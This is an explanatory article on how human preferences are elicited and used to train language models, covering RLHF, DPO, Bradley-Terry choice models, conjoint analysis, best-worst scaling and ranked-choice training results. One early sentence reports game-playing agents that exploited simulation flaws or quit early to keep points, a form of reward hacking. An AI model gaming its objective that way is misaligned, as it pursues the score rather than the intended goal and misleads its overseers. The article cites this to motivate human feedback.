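# Markets, surveys and pairwise ratings for eliciting human preferences in AI training

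## How preferences are measured and how AI training uses them

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people prefer, by asking them or by watching what they choose. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have used it for about a century, on subjects including handwriting samples, pork roasts and commuter trains. Companies that build language models now use it on a large scale. They show people responses from a model, record which ones people like better, and adjust the model to give more responses like those. This adjustment is called preference-based fine-tuning, and the people who supply the data are called labelers.

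Developers usually measure preferences with pairwise comparisons, in which a labeler picks the better of two responses. Comparisons are quick, and almost anyone can make them. But they don't show how much better the chosen response was, and when a developer pools comparisons from many labelers, it is hard to tell whether the labelers disagreed with each other or were each undecided. Marketing science, survey research and economics use other formats, including designed choice experiments, questions about prices, vote budgets and auctions, and researchers have begun to try these on AI systems. Judging these attempts requires knowing how training uses comparisons.

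### Why developers ask people

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. That is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, so the second goal has to come from another source. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this distinction when it described InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI.

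A developer could try to write the goal as a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes cases where this went wrong because software agents in games exploited flaws in the simulation for extra points, or quit early to avoid losing points. A developer could also have people write ideal responses for the model to imitate, but this requires people who can do the task well, and the model struggles to do better than they do. Judging responses is easier than either approach. For example, most people who cannot define a good condolence letter can still tell which of two is better.

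*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that software could learn a goal entirely from people's pairwise comparisons. The researchers trained software to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving it a score. Instead, people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than numerical scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains, and the answers were just as useful for learning.

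### From one pick to a trained model

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example of preference data. A student asks a model how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a short explanation and a new deadline. The other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeler picks the first. The dataset records the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

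For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to imitate responses the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Then they had the contractors rank responses to 33,000 prompts, showing each contractor four to nine responses at once to save time. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

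The next step turns picks into numbers. A reward model is a second network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score $r(x,y)$, a prediction of how much people will like the response. The Bradley-Terry model connects the scores to the picks. It assumes that the chance of a labeler picking $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

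Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal scores, the labeler has a 50% chance of picking either one. With a score gap of 2.2, the chance of picking the higher-scoring response is $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or about 90%, which is odds of about nine to one. Doubling the gap to 4.4 squares the odds, to about 81 to one.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

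$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the reward model scores the apology 2.2 points above the rude reply. This record adds about 0.1 to the loss if the labeler picked the apology, and about 2.3 if the labeler picked the rude reply. The larger loss pushes the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Adding five points to every response to the same prompt leaves every probability unchanged, so the formula doesn't determine where zero lies. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

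In the last step the language model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy here, written $\pi$, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. Training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses, and the second penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses resembling those that labelers saw, and without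 a penalty the policy might collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Developers usually maximize this objective by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The best possible policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

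where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how much depends on $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a score gap of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the better response by nine. With $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies them by $e^{22}$, more than three billion. Small errors in the scores can therefore become large errors in behaviour, a danger that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, also stress.

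Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets to the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the last formula around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write, which is very expensive even to estimate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores on the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Call the part of the score that survives $s(x,y)$. It compares how likely the policy makes a response with how likely the starting model made it, and putting it in place of the reward model's score gives a loss that one can compute from the language model alone:

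$$s(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with a stronger push for pairs the current model still ranks in the wrong order. DPO is much easier to run than RLHF, and according to the review *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it has become a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Labelers still answer the same questions, and the method still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Constitutional AI differs more from RLHF. The model criticises and revises its own responses against a written list of principles, which replaces many of the human comparisons, though somebody still has to choose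 the principles.

Labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters, so the method worked well by its own measure. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the reward model cannot represent their disagreement because it returns a single score per response.

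### A formula with several inventors

The mathematics in these steps is much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone asked how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. When the same observer compares the same two specimens several times, the answers vary, which Thurstone attributed to fluctuation in the impression each specimen makes. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more their impressions overlap and the more evenly the judgments split, so the proportion of wins gives the distance between them. In his simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate equally and follow a bell curve, a specimen that wins 60% of the time is about 0.36 units above its rival, and one that wins 90% of the time is about 1.8 units above, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single impression.

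The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have been the first to propose the logistic version, in 1929, for chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952. Bradley (1982) recalled in *Paired Comparisons* that his interest came from taste tests, where people tire quickly and choosing between two samples is about as much as they can manage. He added that the logistic curve and Thurstone's bell curve give very similar results in practice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same rule from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available.

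Economists derived the Bradley-Terry formula from random utility. Utility is a number for how much an option is worth to a person. Suppose a person choosing between $A$ and $B$ gives them utilities $r(A)+\varepsilon_A$ and $r(B)+\varepsilon_B$, where the $r$ terms are stable and the $\varepsilon$ terms are random. The person picks the option with the higher utility, which is $A$ whenever $\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A$ is smaller than $r(A)-r(B)$. If the random terms are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, their difference follows the logistic curve. The probability of choosing $A$ is then $\sigma(r(A)-r(B))$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Daniel McFadden turned this into a working method for studying travel, which he published in 1974. He later wrote in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak,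 and that the method had since become a standard tool in marketing.

AI researchers knowingly adopted the formula. Christiano and colleagues cited Bradley and Terry as well as Luce, and compared their scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points also predicts who wins. Their one change was to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. This capped predicted probabilities at 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a reward model in economic terms as a binary logit, fitted by maximum likelihood to choices between responses.

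Thurstone and McFadden interpreted the randomness differently. Thurstone's theory began with one observer whose judgment wavers. McFadden had in mind a population in which tastes differ, so that some people take the bus and others drive. The same formula fits both cases. When $A$ wins 60% of the comparisons, everyone may lean slightly towards $A$, or 60% of people may always want $A$ and the rest never do. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a crowd of judges like a single wavering one only "if the group is not split in some curious way".

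In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, pooling the results hid a disagreement between two judges. The judges tasted roasts from pigs raised on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first diet won 1 of its 10 comparisons with the first judge and 7 of 10 with the second. When the judges' results were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is no more variation than chance would produce. Bradley found that the diets did matter, and that the effect came almost entirely from the disagreement between the judges.

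### Which is better, and by how much

Ordinal data show only which option is better, while cardinal data also show by how much. A pairwise comparison is ordinal, yet the reward model's scores look cardinal, since one gap can be twice as large as another. The extra information comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption that the more often people choose one option over another, the more strongly they prefer it.

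*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a case where the frequency of choices doesn't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response contains accurate health information and the other contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody picks the better response in both pairs, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large. In real datasets, most pairs receive only one comparison, so there is no frequency to observe, and any estimate of strength has to come from patterns across other prompts and responses.

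Training can improve some responses while making others worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test items through a DPO run and found that 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average improved. Ordinal data alone is not enough to determine which of these trade-offs are worth making. More generally, Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always select the most preferred model from those available. Their theorem concerns a single person's preferences (they have the developer in mind), so the problem arises even before different people's views are combined.

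This problem is sharper with several people. Suppose, for the rest of the discussion, that 100 people compare response A with response B. Sixty prefer A, each by 1 unit of utility, and 40 prefer B, each by 3 units. Everyone always picks the response they prefer.

If 60 people prefer response A and 40 prefer response B, the logistic loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A winning is 60%, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, in favour of A. The gap would be the same if the 40 who prefer B cared a thousand times as much. But if choosing A gives the 60 a total gain of 60 units of utility and choosing B gives the 40 a total gain of 120, B is the better response by total utility, by a factor of two.

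Fine-tuning can then widen A's lead. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ gives A 60% of the time, matching the vote. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A about 98% of the time.

This result depends on the assumption that people never waver. If instead each person chooses with Bradley-Terry noise around their own utilities, a member of the sixty, with a gap of 1, picks A 73% of the time, and a member of the forty, with a gap of 3, picks B 95% of the time. On average A now wins only about 46 of 100 comparisons, and the fitted scores favour B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) attributes this to the noise itself: noiseless votes give no information about how strongly people feel, whereas noisy choices give some, because people waver less when they care more. Asking one person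 to compare the same pair many times would reveal that person's utilities almost exactly. There is no such guarantee with a crowd of unidentified users who may each answer only once. Doubling every strength, to 2 units and 6, puts A back in front with about 53 wins, although the ratio between the two groups' strengths is unchanged. The result therefore depends on how much people waver, which seems a poor reason for preferring one response to the other.

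### Other ways of asking, and how to judge them

Methods for eliciting preferences fall into three families that overlap somewhat: comparisons, surveys and markets. Comparisons include plain pairwise choices and two refinements from marketing. In conjoint analysis, researchers design the options so that choices among whole products (or whole responses) reveal how much people value each feature. In best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff, people pick the best and worst items from a small set. Surveys ask more directly, for instance by having people rate a response or say how a model ought to behave in general. Market methods, which include auctions, require people to give something up for their answers. Researchers may measure how strongly people feel by their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up for an option. In quadratic voting, people spend a budget of credits, and casting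 $n$ votes on one issue uses $n^2$ credits.

Four tests apply to every method in these families. The first is test-retest reliability, which is whether a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers instead compares different people's answers, and a labeler who always repeats their own answers can still disagree with everyone else.

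Preference measurements are valid if they predict what they are supposed to predict. McFadden tested his method before the San Francisco area opened its BART rail system. His team surveyed residents, fitted a choice model, and forecast that 6.3% of work trips would go by BART. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that his team had been partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. A close forecast therefore does not prove that each estimated preference was correct. AI training seldom allows such a clean comparison between forecasts and actual behavior. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly by asking labelers again, and they noted that a labeler, who sees only the prompt, may misjudge what the user who wrote it wanted.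 Questions about prices are also subject to hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real.

A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. A majority vote between two responses is strategyproof, since voting for the response one likes less can only hurt. Cardinal questions, which ask how strong a preference is, provide information that comparisons lack, but they also give people a reason to exaggerate. In the running example, if all sixty people who prefer A claim a preference of 3 units when the truth is 1, A's total rises to 180 and beats B's 120. Prices and vote budgets are attempts to discourage this by making people spend more money or votes to express a stronger preference.

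The last test is how a method combines different people's answers. Counting how many people prefer each option gives A. Utilitarian welfare, the sum or average of everyone's utility, gives B. A single reward model combines answers in its own way, which Halpern and colleagues show is much like an eighteenth-century voting rule when there are many responses to rank. None of these rules is neutral. The utilitarian rule also needs a unit that means the same thing for everyone, because B wins only if each of the forty people who prefer it cares more than one and a half times as much as each of the sixty who prefer A. Comparisons can't establish that ratio. Prices in dollars or budgets of credits can provide a number for it, but only by assuming that a dollar or a credit is worth the same to each person who spends it.

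## Conjoint analysis and best-worst questions applied to model responses

Pairwise comparisons show a developer which response people picked, but not why. In conjoint analysis, the researcher starts by listing the features that might affect people's choices, then writes responses that combine those features according to a plan.

PRISM, a public dataset of ratings of model responses, includes a survey that asked participants what mattered to them before they saw any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave helpfulness an average importance of 89.6, factual accuracy 88.7 and fluency 86.8. People rate almost everything as very important when they don't have to give anything up for it. Participants who prioritised a quality later favoured models that other participants saw as strong on it, but they did not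 favour responses that scored higher on text measures of that quality. Developers need to know how people trade one good quality for another, and choosing between whole responses forces people to make that trade-off.

### Eight responses and four questions

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator, and a researcher wants to know how people value three features of the response. It can be short or long, it can be plain or hedged with phrases like "this may depend", and it can name a source or not. Three features with two levels each give $2\times2\times2=8$ profiles. The researcher writes all eight so that they contain the same advice, then pairs each one with its exact opposite. This makes four questions. Suppose 100 people answer each of them, with these invented results:

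| Question | Long response | Short response | People who pick the long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hedged, source | plain, no source | 69 |
| 2 | hedged, no source | plain, source | 23 |
| 3 | plain, source | hedged, no source | 88 |
| 4 | plain, no source | hedged, source | 50 |

Assume that a response's score is the sum of the values of its features, and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Write $b_L$, $b_H$ and $b_S$ for the values of length, hedging and a source. The difference between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds of picking the first response, which for question 1 is $\ln(69/31)$, or 0.80. The four questions give four equations:

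$$\begin{aligned} b_L+b_H+b_S&=0.80\\ b_L+b_H-b_S&=-1.21\\ b_L-b_H+b_S&=1.99\\ b_L-b_H-b_S&=0 \end{aligned}$$

Averaging all four equations cancels the hedging and source terms, leaving $b_L=0.40$. Reversing the signs of the last two equations before averaging gives $b_H=-0.60$, and reversing the second and fourth gives $b_S=1.00$. Marketing researchers call these numbers part-worths. In this example, people like a source two and a half times as much as extra length, and they dislike hedging. A real study would have more features and uneven data, so the researcher would fit the part-worths by minimising the same logistic loss that trains a reward model.

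The part-worths also predict choices that nobody was asked to make. A short, plain response with a source scores 1.00, and a long, plain response without one scores 0.40. The predicted chance of picking the short one is $\sigma(1.00 - 0.40) = \sigma(0.60)$, or about 65%. The researcher can check the model by showing this pair to a new group of people.

The prediction could fail if the features interact. People might value a source more in a long response, where there is more to check. Pairing every profile with its opposite can't reveal this, because the four questions measure only the average value of a source across short and long responses. To detect an interaction, the researcher would have to use some of the other 24 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight profiles. Adding price as a fourth feature would express the part-worths in money, although hypothetical bias may inflate the amounts.

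### Separating features that occur together

Suppose instead that a developer collects ordinary comparisons in which every long response happens to name a source. The developer can observe only the combined effect of length and a source, which is 1.40, or a win rate of about 80%. Values of 0.40 for length and 1.00 for a source fit the data as well as 1.40 for length and 0 for a source. If the reward model learns the second pair of values, training will produce long responses without sources.

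Features in real datasets are rarely correlated this strongly, but reward models do learn to favor longer responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a model trained against a reward model built from human preferences in English. The trained model's responses became much longer, well beyond the lengths in the reward model's own training data. With a multilingual reward model, responses became slightly shorter.

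Statistics can do part of the work of a designed experiment. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a choice model to 115,396 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors judge anonymous responses from two randomly assigned models. They measured thirteen features of each response, including its length and hedging, and had a language model score its accuracy from 0 to 10. For a person with average tastes, with everything else equal:

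- a response with a perfect accuracy score beats one that scores 7 about 57% of the time
- a response that scores 7 beats one that scores 3 about 73% of the time
- a response that is one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time
- a response with a table beats the same response without one 54% of the time, although 42% of people prefer it without.

Accuracy mattered most overall, but extra length was worth slightly more than the last three points of accuracy. On average, people slightly disliked hedging, but their preferences varied widely.

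These estimates hold a feature constant only if the researchers measured it. If they didn't measure completeness, and longer responses are also more complete, the estimated value of length may include some of the value of completeness. The accuracy scores are uncertain too. When a second language model rescored a sample, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of responses, even after the researchers grouped the scores into low, middle and high. In a conjoint study, the researcher would instead lengthen a response without adding facts, or insert an error without changing the length.

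A designed study can only measure features that somebody thought to include. The PRISM survey never asked about length, formatting or refusal language, but Chen and colleagues found that these features were at least as closely associated with ratings as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. It would make sense to search ordinary comparison data for features that seem to matter, and then test them in a designed experiment.

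### Estimates for one person

The worked example produced one set of part-worths from 400 answers. A company that wants to adapt responses to each user needs a set for each person, and one person may answer only a dozen questions. Marketing researchers handle this with hierarchical Bayes estimation, which combines each person's answers with what is known about everyone else. In *Beyond conjoint analysis*, Netzer, Toubia, Bradlow and colleagues (2008) cite a 1996 version meant to recover differences between people from shortened questionnaires.

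The method has two levels. Part-worths vary across the population with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and each person $i$ has their own part-worths $b_i$, drawn from that distribution. After a person has made $T$ choices, the estimate of $b_i$ follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(b_i \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; \mathcal{N}(b_i;\, m, \Sigma)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{choice}_t \mid b_i)$$

The first factor pulls the estimate towards the population average, and the second pulls it towards the person's own answers. The computer estimates $m$ and $\Sigma$ from everyone's answers at the same time.

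Fradkin and colleagues estimate the value of length at about 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across users. Suppose one user's dozen choices suggest a value of −0.2, with a standard error of 0.6. The method treats both as bell curves and weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the user's answers get a weight of 20% and the combined estimate is 0.28. With ten times as many choices, the standard error would fall to 0.19 and the estimate would drop to about zero. For links, where the standard deviation across users is 1.5, the same dozen answers would get a weight of 86%. The method therefore gives more weight to an individual's answers when people are known to differ more.

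Fradkin and colleagues simulated how much a company could gain by selecting responses based on users' tastes. For each prompt, a program chose among ten models' responses. When it used only the average user's tastes, simulated users preferred its selections to the best single model's responses 54% of the time. When it used each user's exact tastes, they preferred its selections 65% of the time. Estimating each user's tastes from 40 choices closed 58% of the utility gap between using average tastes and using exact ones.

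Real people's preferences have been harder to learn than those of the simulated users, who behaved exactly as the choice model assumes. PRISM participants held a median of six conversations each, which Chen and colleagues found too few to estimate individual part-worths well, even though people differed consistently in how much they cared about length. Adding personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while improving the model that treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points. More promisingly, people who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so a direct request about a concrete feature may be as informative as many comparisons.

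### Choosing the next question

Some questions provide more information than others. When pairs differ in the same features by the same amounts, the information in an answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability with which the researcher expects a person to pick one of the responses. The information is greatest when $p$ is 50%. In the rice example, question 4 split people evenly and question 3 split them 88 to 12, so an answer to question 4 provides more than twice as much information. In adaptive conjoint analysis, a computer updates its estimate of a person's part-worths after every answer, then picks a question whose answer it can't yet predict. The idea is old in marketing. Netzer and colleagues cite a version from 1987 and another, for choice questions, from 2004.

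AI developers have a similar problem, because they can generate far more responses than labelers can compare. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, select questions using the theory of optimal experiments. They represent each response by a list of numerical features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them, as in conjoint analysis. For question $i$, the columns of a matrix $A_i$ hold the differences between the features of the responses on offer. The method looks for the share $\pi_i$ of the budget to spend on each question that solves

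$$\max_{\pi}\; \log\det\Big(\sum_i \pi_i A_iA_i^{\top}\Big)$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of uncertainty around the estimated weights. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the same shares also minimise a bound on the largest prediction error for any question. They also prove that a best solution needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different questions, where $d$ is the number of features, however many are available.

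An optimal plan for choosing questions can do much better than picking them at random. In one example, all the questions but one provide information about the same feature. With 1,000 questions, random selection would pick the remaining one about once in 1,000 draws, while the optimal plan asks it half the time. Unlike an adaptive questionnaire, the plan is fixed before anyone answers, so a developer can send a whole batch to labelers at once, but the plan can't then focus on the comparisons that turn out to be close.

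### Best-worst questions

Another way to learn more from each question is to offer more options. Best-worst questions usually offer four. If someone picks A as the best and D as the worst, they prefer A to the other three, and prefer B and C to D. This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared best-worst questions with ratings by using both to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases sound. One set of workers rated each term from −4 to 4, with twenty ratings per term. Others saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each method used about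 64,000 annotations.

The researchers then split the annotations for each method into random halves, scored the terms separately from each half, and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst questions and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst questions needed only 30% as many annotations as ratings to reach 0.95. The gap in correlation was much larger for difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst questions and 0.17 for ratings.

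Comparing random halves of the annotations doesn't measure test-retest reliability. The study also counted a best-worst question as one annotation, although it requires reading four items and making two picks. That takes little effort when the items are single words, but the average response in the Arena data is about 800 tokens long, so four of them would be a lot to read and keep in mind. Best-worst questions are probably better suited to short items, such as rules that a model might follow or one-line descriptions of how it could behave. Like comparisons, they give only relative scores, so one item will be picked as the best even if all four are bad.

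### When formats disagree

An early study suggested that the format of a question strongly affects the preferences people report, which wouldn't happen if people had fixed preferences and reported them accurately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people rate responses from Alpaca, a small language model, on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately compare the same responses in pairs. The ratings and comparisons conflicted in 58% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 did the judging, they conflicted in 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs.

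Those figures overstate how often people reversed themselves, because the researchers counted a conflict whenever two responses received the same rating and an annotator then picked one of them in a comparison. Tied ratings must have been common, since about 80% of responses were rated above 4. Annotators also disagreed with one another within the comparison format. One annotator matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side declared a tie.

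The feedback format affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of several Alpaca responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model's selections improved on plain Alpaca by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model's by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. The researchers suggest that people rewarded dense responses when rating them and paid more attention to accuracy when comparing them.

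In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues studied judgments of paintings rather than model responses. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The researchers measured agreement among the experts with Kendall's $W$, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons still produced higher agreement when each format had the same number of judgments. But comparisons can rank paintings without showing whether the top one is excellent or only the best of a poor group, so the researchers set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on.

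Other results are less favourable to comparisons. In one dataset from *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores from people's pairwise choices correlated at 0.85 with scores that experts assigned directly. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the formats in how well language models' judgments of replies to hate speech agreed with people's.

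The formats may differ mainly when judgments are few and the options are close, which would explain much of this. In Bansal's study, the formats conflicted on pairs that annotators saw as closer in quality. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, best-worst scores and ratings correlated at 0.85 with three annotations per term and 0.93 with twenty. Preference datasets for language models usually have one judgment per pair, so the format probably matters most for them.

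### Training on a choice from five

Developers can train on best-worst answers and rankings by breaking them into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did with rankings. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, instead propose training on the original choice with a method called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. A developer picks a mathematical model of how people choose from a set, then adjusts the language model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

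One option is the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses. With the DPO score $s(x,y)$, the chance that someone picks $y_w$ from a set $S$ is

$$P(y_w \mid S) = \frac{e^{s(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{y\in S} e^{s(x,y)}}$$

and the loss is $-\log P(y_w\mid S)$. With two responses this is exactly DPO. If the labeler also names a second-best response, the probability of picking it from the remaining responses multiplies the first probability.

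The other option, called Mallows-RMJ, ignores the size of score differences. If $d$ responses in the set are better than $y$, the chance of picking $y$ is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. With $\phi=0.5$ and five responses, people pick the best one 52% of the time, the second 26% and the third 13%. In a comparison of two, the better response always wins 67% of the time, whether the other has a spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. Training minimises

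$$-\log\phi(x)\sum_{y\in S,\;y\neq y_w}\sigma\big(s(x,y)-s(x,y_w)\big)$$

The sum is roughly the number of responses that still score higher than the one the labeler picked. The factor in front of it gives more weight to prompts where choices should be consistent. The method estimates this consistency from how certain the language model is about its next words.

Tang and Feng fine-tuned three open-weight models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each model generated five responses per prompt for about 64,000 prompts. A reward model, rather than people, ranked the responses, and other language models judged the results. The table shows Llama's scores on two sets of test prompts. Each score is the percentage of times a judge preferred the trained model's response to that of an older GPT-4 model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for the length of responses.

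| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.40 | 24.76 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 40.24 | 41.24 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| SimPO | 38.84 | 44.15 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 47.69 | 40.12 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.71 | 39.33 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.01 | 41.95 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

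On the first measure, Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses beats DPO by almost 13 points. But about 8.5 of those points appear even when Mallows-RMJ uses the same pairs as DPO, so most of the gain comes from the choice model rather than the richer question. Adjusting for length cuts the lead over DPO to less than a point and puts SimPO ahead. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the lead disappears. Results on the other models are also mixed. On Mistral, Mallows-RMJ wins clearly on both AlpacaEval measures but loses to SimPO on Arena-Hard.

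Asking for the third- and fourth-best of five responses did not improve the AlpacaEval scores over asking for the top two. When Tang and Feng broke the top-two rankings into all the implied pairs and trained on those with DPO, the length-adjusted score fell to 33.02, and training took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours when using the rankings directly.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The multinomial logit has a well-known flaw in how it handles near-identical options, which economists usually illustrate with buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. One would expect half of the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the buses, but the multinomial logit predicts that a third will choose each option.

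This happens because of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom from which Luce derived the formula. The odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ are $e^{s(A)-s(B)}$, which doesn't depend on any other option. If driving and the red bus were equally popular before the blue bus arrived, they must stay equally popular afterwards. Mallows-RMJ drops the axiom but doesn't solve the problem. With $\phi=0.5$ and driving ranked first, adding the blue bus still cuts the share who drive from 67% to 57%.

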